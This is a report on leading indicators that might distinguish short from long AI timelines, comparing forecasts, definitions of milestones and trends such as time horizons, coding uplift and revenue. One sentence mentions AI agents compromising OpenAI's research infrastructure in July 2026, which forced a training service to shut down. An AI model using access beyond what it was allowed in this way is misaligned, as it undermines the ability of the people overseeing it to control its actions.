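# Leading indicators for short and long AI timelines: which measurements can tell the two apart

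## The question and the terms it uses

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI will reach a stated milestone, such as the ability to do most human intellectual work. People usually quote only the median. A forecaster whose median is 2032 thinks the milestone is as likely to come before that year as after it. Governments, companies and researchers use these forecasts to decide how urgently to prepare, and forecasters disagree by decades.

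People with short timelines expect the milestone by about 2030, while people with long timelines expect it in the mid-2030s or decades later. Both sides cite much the same measurements, such as test scores, spending on data centres, the revenue of AI companies, and the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish alone. An indicator is any quantity that someone measures repeatedly and uses as evidence about the timeline. Many indicators have risen steeply for years, and most would have done so whichever side is right. Far fewer are discriminating indicators, which are those that the two sides expect to follow different paths.

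A median also doesn't show how wide a distribution is. About 1,800 people on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, have answered the question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020). In October 2025 their median was June 2033, and the range given with it ran from October 2028 to June 2045. Someone who accepted that whole distribution would belong to neither the short-timelines camp nor the long-timelines camp.

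### Naming the milestone

A forecast date means little unless the forecaster says what should have happened by then. People mean different things by "timelines", and the events they have in mind could be years apart. The AI commentator Zvi lists half a dozen of these meanings in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including the time until a system has some particular capability, until AI has taken over AI research, until the physical world changes, and until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome.

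In October 2026, for example, the investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report ended its nine predictions for the next twelve months with the words "AGI 2027". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Lee (2026), in the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that this is the only prediction Benaich left undefined. Benaich graded his ten predictions from the previous year, counting two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. He holds a prediction with several conditions to all of them, but he can't apply that rule to "AGI 2027" because it states no conditions.

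Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes a related complaint about the AI company Anthropic's forecast of what it calls "powerful AI". It gives Anthropic some credit for predicting anything, but argues that the company should have been more precise and added intermediate predictions for the period before the milestone. Intermediate predictions let others check a forecast before its date arrives, and a good indicator is usually one of them.

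Three definitions recur among the more careful forecasters. Two come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as an AI useful enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI has to be worth more to the company than the entire human team, but it need not beat the best engineer at everything. The definition covers only coding, so an automated coder might still be poor at judging which experiments are worth running.

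The group's second milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, is much broader: an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The third definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments). By Lee's account, the panel counts a system as AGI if it outperforms a professional in the top tenth on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. An AI that could replace a tax lawyer for ten times the lawyer's fee might therefore satisfy the AI Futures Project's definition but would fail the panel's. The panel's skill requirement is lower, though, because it compares the AI with a professional in the top tenth rather than a top expert, and on 90% of the work rather than virtually all of it.

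### Where the forecasts stand

The AI Futures Project moved its dates sharply in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a further milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. All the forecasters in the group now think this will probably happen in 2027. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself.

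The heads of AI companies have also moved their forecasts earlier. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away. He now expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The panel survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* is at the long end of the range.

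The Metaculus forecast lies between them. Its median was September 2032 in a March 2026 copy of the page kept by Longterm Wiki, and October 2032 in Metaculus's own list of questions that July. Its milestone differs from all of those above. The prediction market Manifold reproduces the criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* A single software system must, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which judges question it through text, images and audio. Manifold's traders put the same milestone at 2036. Some of that difference may arise because Manifold shows an average (the expected value) rather than a median, and a tail of very late dates pulls an average later than a median.

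| Forecaster | Milestone | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Automated coder | April 2026 | Median mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | Automated coder | April 2026 | Median mid-2030 |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | Automated coder | August 2026 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | Probably in 2027 |
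| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, in Tom's Guide | AGI | October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus users | First general AI system | July 2026 | Median October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, panel's definition | April–May 2026 | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, panel's definition | April–May 2026 | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

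The automated-coder dates are inconsistent with the other dates. An AI that can replace a company's researchers can presumably also write their code, so a superhuman researcher in 2027 implies an automated coder by then.

The forecasters disagree about the world, and their different definitions explain little of the distance between the top and bottom of the table. The panel's definition requires less skill than the AI Futures Project's and adds only the limit on cost, yet its experts' median is more than twenty years later.

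The conditions attached to each forecast explain some of the gap. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or industry slowdown. The panel's medians instead assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the typical expert probably puts the chance of AGI by 2050 nearer 40% than 50%, although medians across a panel need not combine exactly like this.

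The age of each forecast also matters. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May, half a year before METR's estimate, and its next survey may look different. The panel is not a safe default either. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous eighteen months of progress by more than AI experts had. Forecasters with short timelines have changed their estimates too. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to 2030 during 2025. It moved earlier again after the evidence of 2026.

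Even people who take the November evidence seriously disagree about dates. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if, without an effort to slow down, nobody had built something close to one by the end of 2028. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought that was too confident, so his figures in the table are lower.

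### Leading, coincident and lagging series

An indicator that can tell short timelines from long ones only after the milestone has passed is of little use to anyone who has to prepare for it, so this report distinguishes indicators by timing. A leading indicator moves before the change it signals, a coincident indicator moves with it, and a lagging indicator moves after it.

The term "leading indicator" comes from the study of business cycles. In 1937, as the American economy fell back into recession, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked the National Bureau of Economic Research for statistics that would signal the next recovery. Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell compared the turns in several hundred series with the dates when past recessions ended, and listed the 21 they trusted most in *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals* (1938). Their colleague Geoffrey Moore later revised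 the list and sorted it into leading, roughly coincident and lagging groups. In the modern American versions, building permits are a leading indicator, payroll employment is a coincident one, and the average length of unemployment is a lagging one.

Burns and Mitchell could test a candidate indicator against many past recoveries, but AGI has never happened, so nobody can test its indicators this way. Treating chip orders as a leading indicator of AGI therefore assumes a theory about what causes AGI, and the indicator's reliability depends on how good that theory is.

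A series leads or lags only relative to a particular event, which is another reason to name the milestone. Coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers, should climb steeply as the automated coder gets close, so it is a nearly coincident indicator for that milestone. It might lead top-expert-dominating AI by years, provided that faster coding speeds up the research that produces better AI. Job losses among programmers would probably lag the automated coder but could still come before top-expert-dominating AI.

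A leading indicator doesn't always discriminate between short and long timelines. Companies order chips well before they train models on them, so chip orders give early notice of larger training runs, but a forecaster with long timelines may also expect orders to grow for some years. Other indicators can discriminate between the two but give little warning. If economic growth jumped to several times its usual rate, that would be strong evidence against long timelines, but it would come too late for most preparations.

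### Why a rising line is weak evidence

Forecasters with short and long timelines both expect most measurements to keep rising for several more years. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 can still expect benchmark scores to rise in 2027, companies to keep buying chips, and office workers to keep using chatbots. Suppose she gives a measurement a 90% chance of rising next year, and a forecaster with short timelines gives it 95%. A rise would be almost no evidence about which of them is right, because the ratio of those two probabilities (the likelihood ratio) is close to one. The same rise would be much stronger evidence if she had expected the measurement to be flat by then.

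By contrast, the AI Futures Project moved its dates a long way in its November revision because a new figure surprised even its most bullish forecaster. From METR's report, Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI was speeding up overall progress to about 1.7 times its historical pace. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026. A figure in line with their models would have given them little reason to move their dates. The input from METR is uncertain, however, and METR would not be surprised if the true pace of progress at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

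Sceptics can accept that a measure is rising and dispute how fast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks behind short forecasts imply. OpenAI's internal figure for the length of task that its AI completes 80% of the time grew between June and October 2026, but Naam says it grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations from METR's benchmark had predicted. Saying only that task lengths are increasing is therefore consistent with both his position and that of his opponents.

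The same difficulty runs through the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which officials wrote to help departments test their policies against different futures. It sets out three trajectories, according to whether AI progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off:

- If progress has slowed, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks.
- If progress has continued, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks and outperforms them in certain domains.
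- If progress has taken off, AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The office built five scenarios on these trajectories and treated estimates of their likelihood as out of scope. That is defensible for testing policies, since an official only needs to ask whether a policy would work in each scenario. But it means the official has no starting probabilities to revise when new data come in.

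The third trajectory is nearly the same as the definition of top-expert-dominating AI, so it belongs with short timelines, and the first belongs with long ones. The second is harder to classify, because AI that matched most humans at most cognitive tasks in 2030 would confirm the short-timelines view under a loose milestone and the long-timelines view under a strict one.

An official also could not use the most obvious series, adoption and job losses, to work out which of the three trajectories the world was on. The Government Office for Science expects adoption to keep increasing, at varying speeds, and notes that even after a significant slowdown developers could still gain capability by finding new ways to build AI into products. In the Open Frontier scenario, AI progress slows but labour displacement is considerable. In Augmented Growth, progress continues, labour markets adapt and many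 new roles appear. An official who took heavy job losses as proof of fast AI progress could therefore pick the wrong trajectory.

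## What the short-timelines view says must keep rising

People who expect the milestone by about 2030 mostly base their case on AI research rather than on jobs or adoption. They argue that AI already does a growing share of the work of building better AI, and that progress will speed up as this share grows. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) makes the case from inside an AI company. The length of task that AI can finish alone has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven. If that continues, AI could finish tasks that take a skilled person days in 2026, and tasks that take weeks in 2027.

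One objection is that AI still can't judge which problems are worth working on. Anthropic admits that today's methods may never produce that judgement, but replies that brilliant ideas are rare in AI research, and that between them researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which its model Claude is good at. Anthropic also sees no sign of a slowdown in the abilities it can measure: "We have not yet seen that curve bend." Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project similarly describes the past decade as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". He takes two limitations seriously: AI learns little on the job, and it needs far more data than people do. But he doubts that AI has to overcome either before it can speed up AI research dramatically.

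OpenAI has set dates for the same idea. In autumn 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected AI to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, as The Information reported. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, by its own measurements, the company had reached the intern goal, meaning that its AI can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

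The AI Futures Project has turned the argument into a simulation, the AI Futures Model. It traces progress from computing power to automated coding, then to automated research judgement, and finally to AI that improves itself. A stall at any step would delay the milestone, so there is something to measure at each one.

### Effective compute

The chain begins with effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a company doubles its training compute and finds algorithms that need half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute quadruples. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a rival model by Thomas Kwa, assumes that compute currently grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year.

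Nobody can observe effective compute directly, so the AI Futures Project ties it to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. In August 2026 the project put the best score at 161, rising 15 points a year.

Companies can't expand their inputs at recent rates for long. In the AXRP episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, recorded early in 2026, Lifland said that investment, chip production and research staff would all have to grow more slowly within a few years unless AI had automated a lot of work by then. His forecast at the time reflected this, with roughly a 20% chance that an automated coder would arrive by the end of 2027 and a 25% chance that it wouldn't arrive until the late 2030s or after. The short-timelines view therefore needs the later links to form while inputs are still growing fast. The AI Futures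 Project expected that if progress in 2026 turned out to be slow, its forecast might become both later and less certain, because the remaining probability would spread over years of slower growth.

### Coding

More effective compute has to produce AI that can replace a company's programmers. The AI Futures Model's forecasters at first estimated when this would happen by extrapolating METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They then had to guess how long a horizon an automated coder would need. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kokotajlo wonders whether a horizon of a month would be enough or whether it would have to be a hundred years.

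Because of that problem, the group added two other ways in August 2026 to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, one based on coding uplift and one on the leading AI company's revenue. All three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is mildly reassuring, although the forecasters chose the inputs by judgement and concede that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. They now give uplift the most weight because its end point is easier to guess. Kokotajlo guesses that engineers would at that point be working about 20 times as fast as they could without AI.

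So on the short-timelines view, time horizons and coding uplift must both keep rising. If horizons kept doubling while AI still made engineers only twice as fast, the most likely explanation would be that the horizon tasks leave out something that real engineering needs.

### Research judgement

Someone still has to choose which experiments to run and interpret the results, a skill AI researchers call research taste. Lifland treats it as a multiplier: a researcher with five times the taste gets five times as much from the same experiments. Taste matters most once coding labour is plentiful, because a company has a limited number of chips for running experiments. Lifland recalled that in his model even unlimited coding labour would speed up research by only something like 15 times.

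This link is the hardest to measure. Anthropic has tried by finding 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, took a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for its best model of April 2026. The short-timelines view requires this kind of rise, but the percentages overstate how often the models have better ideas than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' ideas only about 20% of the time.

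Other evidence is mixed. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But at OpenAI, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what researchers' coding agents wrote in August 2026.

### The feedback loop

When AI supplies both the code and the judgement, better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. In the AI Futures Model, two numbers determine whether each improvement then comes faster than the last. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency requires accumulated research to grow by β factors of ten, because ideas get harder to find. The same gain improves the AI's research taste, which raises the rate of research by m factors of ten. If m is larger than β, progress accelerates without any new chips.

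Suppose a tenfold gain in efficiency requires ten times the accumulated research, so that β is 1. If that gain makes research 20 times as fast, the next tenfold gain takes half as long, but if it makes research only five times as fast, the next one takes twice as long.

Forecasters disagree about which case is right. Under Lifland's median settings in December 2025, taste alone would not have been enough, since each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the one before. Progress accelerated in 38% of his simulations. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, put the chance that progress accelerates after full automation, at least initially, at about 60%. The short-timelines view could be right in either case, because companies would also be adding chips, which would still advance AI, though more slowly.

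The short-timelines view needs the speed-up from AI to keep growing before full automation. A speed-up that stayed at twofold would not be enough, because a constant speed-up adds less and less to progress as researchers use up the easier discoveries. The group's earlier model, published with the *AI 2027* scenario, wrongly assumed that AI that doubled the speed of research would permanently double the rate of progress. Correcting this mistake, along with lower estimates of how much early AI helps, made the group's forecast date for automated coding about two years later.

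### Why some trends might become faster than exponential

Lifland puts 90% weight on time horizons growing faster than exponentially, with each doubling needing less extra effective compute than the one before. His main argument is that AI will eventually beat the best humans at tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point, and he thinks this change would be gradual.

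He also argues that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. An AI has to learn many separate skills to get from one-minute to five-minute tasks. An AI that could manage a hundred-year project would already know how to plan, notice its mistakes and change course, so it would need to learn little more for a five-hundred-year project.

Coding uplift should rise faster and faster for a different reason, which is that the last few tasks AI takes over make the most difference. If AI does half of a job almost instantly and people do the rest, the job gets done twice as fast. At 90% it gets done ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times as fast.

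The date depends heavily on how sharply the horizon trend steepens. Suppose horizons now double in four months and effective compute grows steadily. If each doubling takes 90% as long as the last, the rate the group used in its *AI 2027* model, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. At 99%, it takes 400 months, or more than 33 years. Yet the first five doublings take about 16 months at 90%, just under 20 at 99%, and exactly 20 on a plain exponential. Several more years of data might not be enough to tell the 99% curve from the exponential.

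Lifland accepts much of this. When the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could just as reasonably make the horizon infinite in 2045, Lifland said that relying on intuition was unavoidable for now. He said an early sign of steepening would be AI's success rate falling less sharply as tasks get longer, but that this didn't seem to be happening yet.

Kwa objects to relying on the steepening because this one setting can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. His own model has 8 parameters instead of 33. It leaves out faster-than-exponential horizon growth and full automation of AI research, and it doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research is still around 2032. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours from what he calls educated guesses, so the exact year deserves little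 weight. The model is more useful for showing that automation still arrives in the early 2030s without the most contested assumption, though that is slightly too late for the short-timelines view. METR's note concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. Kwa defines a wall as growth in compute and staff slowing around 2030, no new architecture appearing, and companies finding nothing else worth spending on.

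When Kokotajlo assumed a plain exponential in December 2025, his model's date for the automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034, or only to 2030 if horizons kept doubling about every four months. He hesitated to treat the recent speed-up as the start of the steepening, because other benchmarks had sped up too and the theory doesn't predict that. He thought a likelier cause was that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) since 2024, which they couldn't keep doing at the same rate. A forecast of 2030 therefore depends on either the four-month doublings lasting or the trend steepening. Otherwise, his date would fall in the mid-2030s, where long timelines begin.

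### What the view requires and what it merely allows

The short-timelines view depends on what happens in AI companies and their research. It doesn't require faster economic growth before the milestone, so flat growth in 2028 wouldn't refute it. Anthropic argues that even AI that builds its own successors wouldn't immediately change how factories, societies or markets work. For instance, no AI, however intelligent, could quickly find out what a drug does over decades of use. The view doesn't require wide adoption either, and a boom in office chatbots wouldn't confirm it, because adoption could spread without short timelines. Anthropic expects major changes even if AI stopped improving now, as companies of 100 people learned to do the work of 1,000.

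AI companies' revenue is closer to the chain because it helps pay for chips. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo said he would count fourfold revenue growth in 2026 as evidence for short timelines and twofold or less as evidence for long ones. But investors can cover a weak year, so slow revenue growth would count against the short-timelines view without breaking the chain.

A stall is informative only if companies were trying to go as fast as they could. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after its agents compromised its research infrastructure, and the amount of reinforcement learning it ran fell sharply. That drop is not evidence that AI progress had reached a technical limit.

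People who expect short timelines seldom say when a stall would change their minds, so most of the dates below are inferences. These dates apply to someone who expects the milestone by about 2030, and a forecast of 2027 would fail sooner.

| Series | Path the view requires | When a stall would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Grows about 2.6-fold a year until AI does much of the research (rate assumed by METR; need for it inferred) | End of 2028, if there is no automated coder (inferred) |
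| Epoch Capabilities Index | Rises by about 15 points a year or more (current rate stated by AI Futures Project; need for it inferred) | End of 2027, after a full year well below that rate (inferred) |
| Time horizon | Doubles about every four months, reaching tasks of several weeks in 2027 (trend stated by Anthropic; need for it inferred) | Mid-2028, if such tasks are still out of reach (inferred) |
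| Coding uplift | Climbs from about 2 times towards 20 times (stated by Kokotajlo) | End of 2028, if it is still below 5 times (inferred) |
| Research taste | Reaches the level of an automated researcher by March 2028 (goal stated by OpenAI) | End of 2028, if skilled researchers still choose clearly better experiments (inferred) |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI | Keeps growing until AI does the research itself (inferred) | End of 2028, if it has stopped growing (inferred) |
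| AI companies' revenue | Not strictly required, but fourfold growth in 2026 would support the view (stated by Kokotajlo) | End of 2026, if it has only doubled or less (stated by Kokotajlo) |
| Economic growth and wide adoption | None before the milestone (inferred from Anthropic's argument) | No date |

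## What the long-timelines view says must slow down

People who expect the milestone in the mid-2030s or later have to explain what will delay it, because the trends described above would bring it sooner if they all continued. Some expect AI's abilities to improve more slowly. Others expect AI to keep getting better at tasks whose results are easy to check, but to improve slowly at messy work that calls for judgement over weeks or months. A third group thinks AI may soon be able to do a great deal of work, but that employers will take decades to reorganise around it. No single measurement tests all three views, because one group may expect a measure to keep rising while another expects it to flatten.

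### Erdil's two decades

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, put his median for the full automation of remote work about 20 years away, with around a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. He starts from revenue because no benchmark measures how much remote work AI could take over. By his estimate, employers worldwide pay about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do remotely. If the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant rate, it would reach that sum in seven or eight years.

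Erdil expects growth to slow well before then. Internet companies' revenue doubled about every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice more since 2000. For AI, he prefers a curve on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling of revenue. If the first doubling took a year, the fourth would take nearly three. His claim that any slowdown would lead to multi-decade timelines seems too strong, because if the growth rate fell by only 10% per doubling, eight doublings would take about twelve years instead of eight.

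Erdil also doubts that AI research will speed itself up enough to prevent the slowdown. A researcher's job is messy, so he doesn't expect it to be much easier to automate than remote work in general. Experiments also need chips and data, however many automated researchers a company has. He concedes that these arguments aren't very strong. He gives about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithms will improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubles. He expects a broader feedback loop, running through the whole economy, to start only after AI has automated much of it.

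His other argument concerns the cost of running AI. According to Moravec's paradox, the tasks that evolution has made easy for people are the hardest for machines. Erdil notes that computers are billions of times faster than humans at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at research tasks that take many steps. He infers that AI able to do all remote work would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people now doing it. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy roughly ten times the computing power of all human brains. The 20-year estimate is rough because he doesn't know whether AI will use computing power more or less efficiently than brains do.

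### If capability itself slows

Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks AI could fully automate AI research by 2028 but sees a real chance that it will take until the mid-2030s. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) gives several reasons it could take that long. Like Lifland, he expects training to expand more slowly by about 2030, because AI companies will already be using so many of the world's chips. AI may also lack some crucial ability that present methods can't easily train, such as learning from few examples. Even a company that replaced all its researchers with AI might only double its rate of progress, because it would still be short of chips for experiments.

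If Wiblin is right, the Epoch Capabilities Index and time horizons should both flatten, while revenue could keep rising for years as customers find new uses for existing models. But the slowdown he describes begins around 2030, so steep rises until then wouldn't contradict his view. The speed-up of AI research is a better early test, since a shortage of chips should limit it as soon as coding takes little effort.

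In July 2026 Wiblin found the evidence on this point mildly reassuring for people worried about rapid progress. Anthropic's internal version of the index had jumped with Claude Mythos Preview, gaining about six months of progress in three. Progress then returned to its old rate over the next two months, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research. Wiblin thought the jump most likely happened because Mythos was a much bigger model, and said it would be "a big deal" if the next release showed progress speeding up again. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate is close to the speed-up he described. It makes a slowdown in the next year or two seem less likely, though one could still come around 2030.

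### If messy work lags

Wiblin thinks the strongest argument is about how companies train AI. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check thousands of attempts quickly. A chief executive's decisions may take months or years to have visible effects, and even then it can be unclear whether they were right. Companies might therefore produce superhuman coders that are still mediocre managers. Whether this happens depends on how much training on checkable tasks also improves AI at uncheckable ones. If it helps a lot, more of the same training might close the gap, but Wiblin knows of no published evidence that settles this.

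By mid-2026, AI did much better on well-specified tasks than on messy projects. On OpenAI's GDPval, a test of well-specified tasks from 44 professions, the best models went from beating human experts about 40% of the time to over 95% within a year, although AI graded the later answers. On AA-Briefcase, which gives AI a month's worth of messy project work, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met every requirement on only about 3% of tasks. Andon Labs also put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, though Wiblin points out that many human owners do no better.

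A gap measured at one moment doesn't show whether AI is catching up on messy work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had workers evaluate AI on text-based tasks from many jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They project 88–97% by 2030 for most text-based tasks. The measured improvement is steady, but the tasks are short and the data end before the coding agents of late 2025.

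People who hold this version of the view can accept very long time horizons on coding tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at easily checked software tasks that would take people years or decades. Even so, he put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%.

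This version of the long-timelines view requires reliability to lag behind accuracy. An agent that gets 70% of tasks right may succeed at the same 70% every time, or it may fail unpredictably at any of them, and a company can leave it unsupervised only in the first case. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his team at Princeton tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points (Narayanan 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*).

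Wiblin says it would be "a really big update" for him if AI-run shops turned a profit and competed successfully with human managers.

### If use spreads slowly

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will be transformative, perhaps on the scale of electricity, but that the transformation will take decades. Better models have to become useful products, and people have to learn to use them. Then organisations and laws have to change, which is the slowest stage. When electricity arrived, factory owners at first just replaced their steam engines with electric generators, which didn't work well. It took 40 years to develop factories laid out around an assembly line, with new ways of training and hiring workers.

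On this view, the delay comes after the AI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that impacts will be slow, but "not because capabilities will hit a wall". They add that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's opinion of their view.

In July 2026, Narayanan said the view holds unless a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, makes AI's future impacts very different from its past ones. He uses software engineering as an early test because engineers adopted coding agents quickly. Writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. Engineers still have to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result, and he thinks those parts may be growing.

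On the long-timelines view, employment, productivity and the amount of important work that companies leave to AI without supervision should change slowly. Benchmarks, time horizons and coding uplift could all rise steeply without contradicting it. Someone could expect an automated coder in 2028 and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the economy, so their view implies long timelines only for economic milestones. Many economists seem to hold a similar view. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which economists projected economic growth of just 3.5% a year by 2050, even if AI outperformed top humans at research and coding by 2030.

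Testing this view with economic data would be very slow, but Narayanan and Kapoor have offered some earlier checks. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard into a warning system for agents with the ability needed to transform a field. They say such agents would "much more acutely stress" their claims about barriers outside the technology.

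| Version | Should flatten or change slowly | May keep rising without harm to the view | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability slows | Epoch Capabilities Index, time horizons and the speed-up of AI research, by about 2030 (inferred from Wiblin) | Revenue and adoption; test scores until about 2030 (inferred) | AI revenue doubling every year until 2033 (Erdil would be surprised); research progress speeding up again (Wiblin) |
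| Messy work lags | Reliability, completed long projects and profits of AI-run businesses (inferred) | Coding horizons, GDPval and other tests with clear answers (inferred) | AI-run shops that compete successfully with human managers (stated by Wiblin) |
| Use spreads slowly | Employment effects, productivity and unsupervised use in important work (inferred) | Every measure of capability (stated by Narayanan and Kapoor) | A sudden break in AI's effects on the economy (stated by Narayanan) |

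### Expectations that have failed

In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said it would take another decade to make AI agents work. By December he was comparing them to a "powerful alien tool". Other sceptics had argued that AI couldn't do significant jobs until it could keep learning from experience or had a new architecture. Wiblin saw no progress on either, but agents still became useful, apparently because companies trained them with more data and computing power. A sceptic can reply that coding is unusually easy to check, so success there is weak evidence about messy work. That reply is reasonable, but it would be more persuasive from someone who had predicted good coding agents.

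Wiblin has also withdrawn much of his argument that AI might soon cost more than the people it replaced. He made it in January 2026, suggesting that more than half of the previous year's gains might have come from using more computing power on each answer. Redwood Research then found that AI's cost had stayed at around 3% of a human's as tasks grew longer. This finding also weakens Erdil's expectation that AI would become slow and expensive on long tasks, although the analysis covered only the tasks in METR's benchmark.

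The slowdown in revenue growth that Erdil expected hadn't begun by August 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) tripled in a year to over $40 billion. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in one quarter. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* concludes that very long timelines would now require revenue growth to slow dramatically, and that anyone who predicts this bears the burden of proof. Erdil's forecast hasn't failed yet, since he said only that eight years of annual doubling would surprise him.

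Another of his expectations, about revenue per chip, looks weaker. In 2025 he estimated that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each chip equivalent to an Nvidia H100, no more than when ChatGPT appeared. He saw no reason to expect a dramatic increase until AI had automated the economy, and thought the figure might fall by 2030. But Wiblin says the world's computing power is tripling every year. By that figure, OpenAI's revenue has kept pace and Anthropic's has grown much faster. The price of renting an H100 also rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026. Revenue per chip has therefore probably increased, though nobody in this debate has published an updated estimate.

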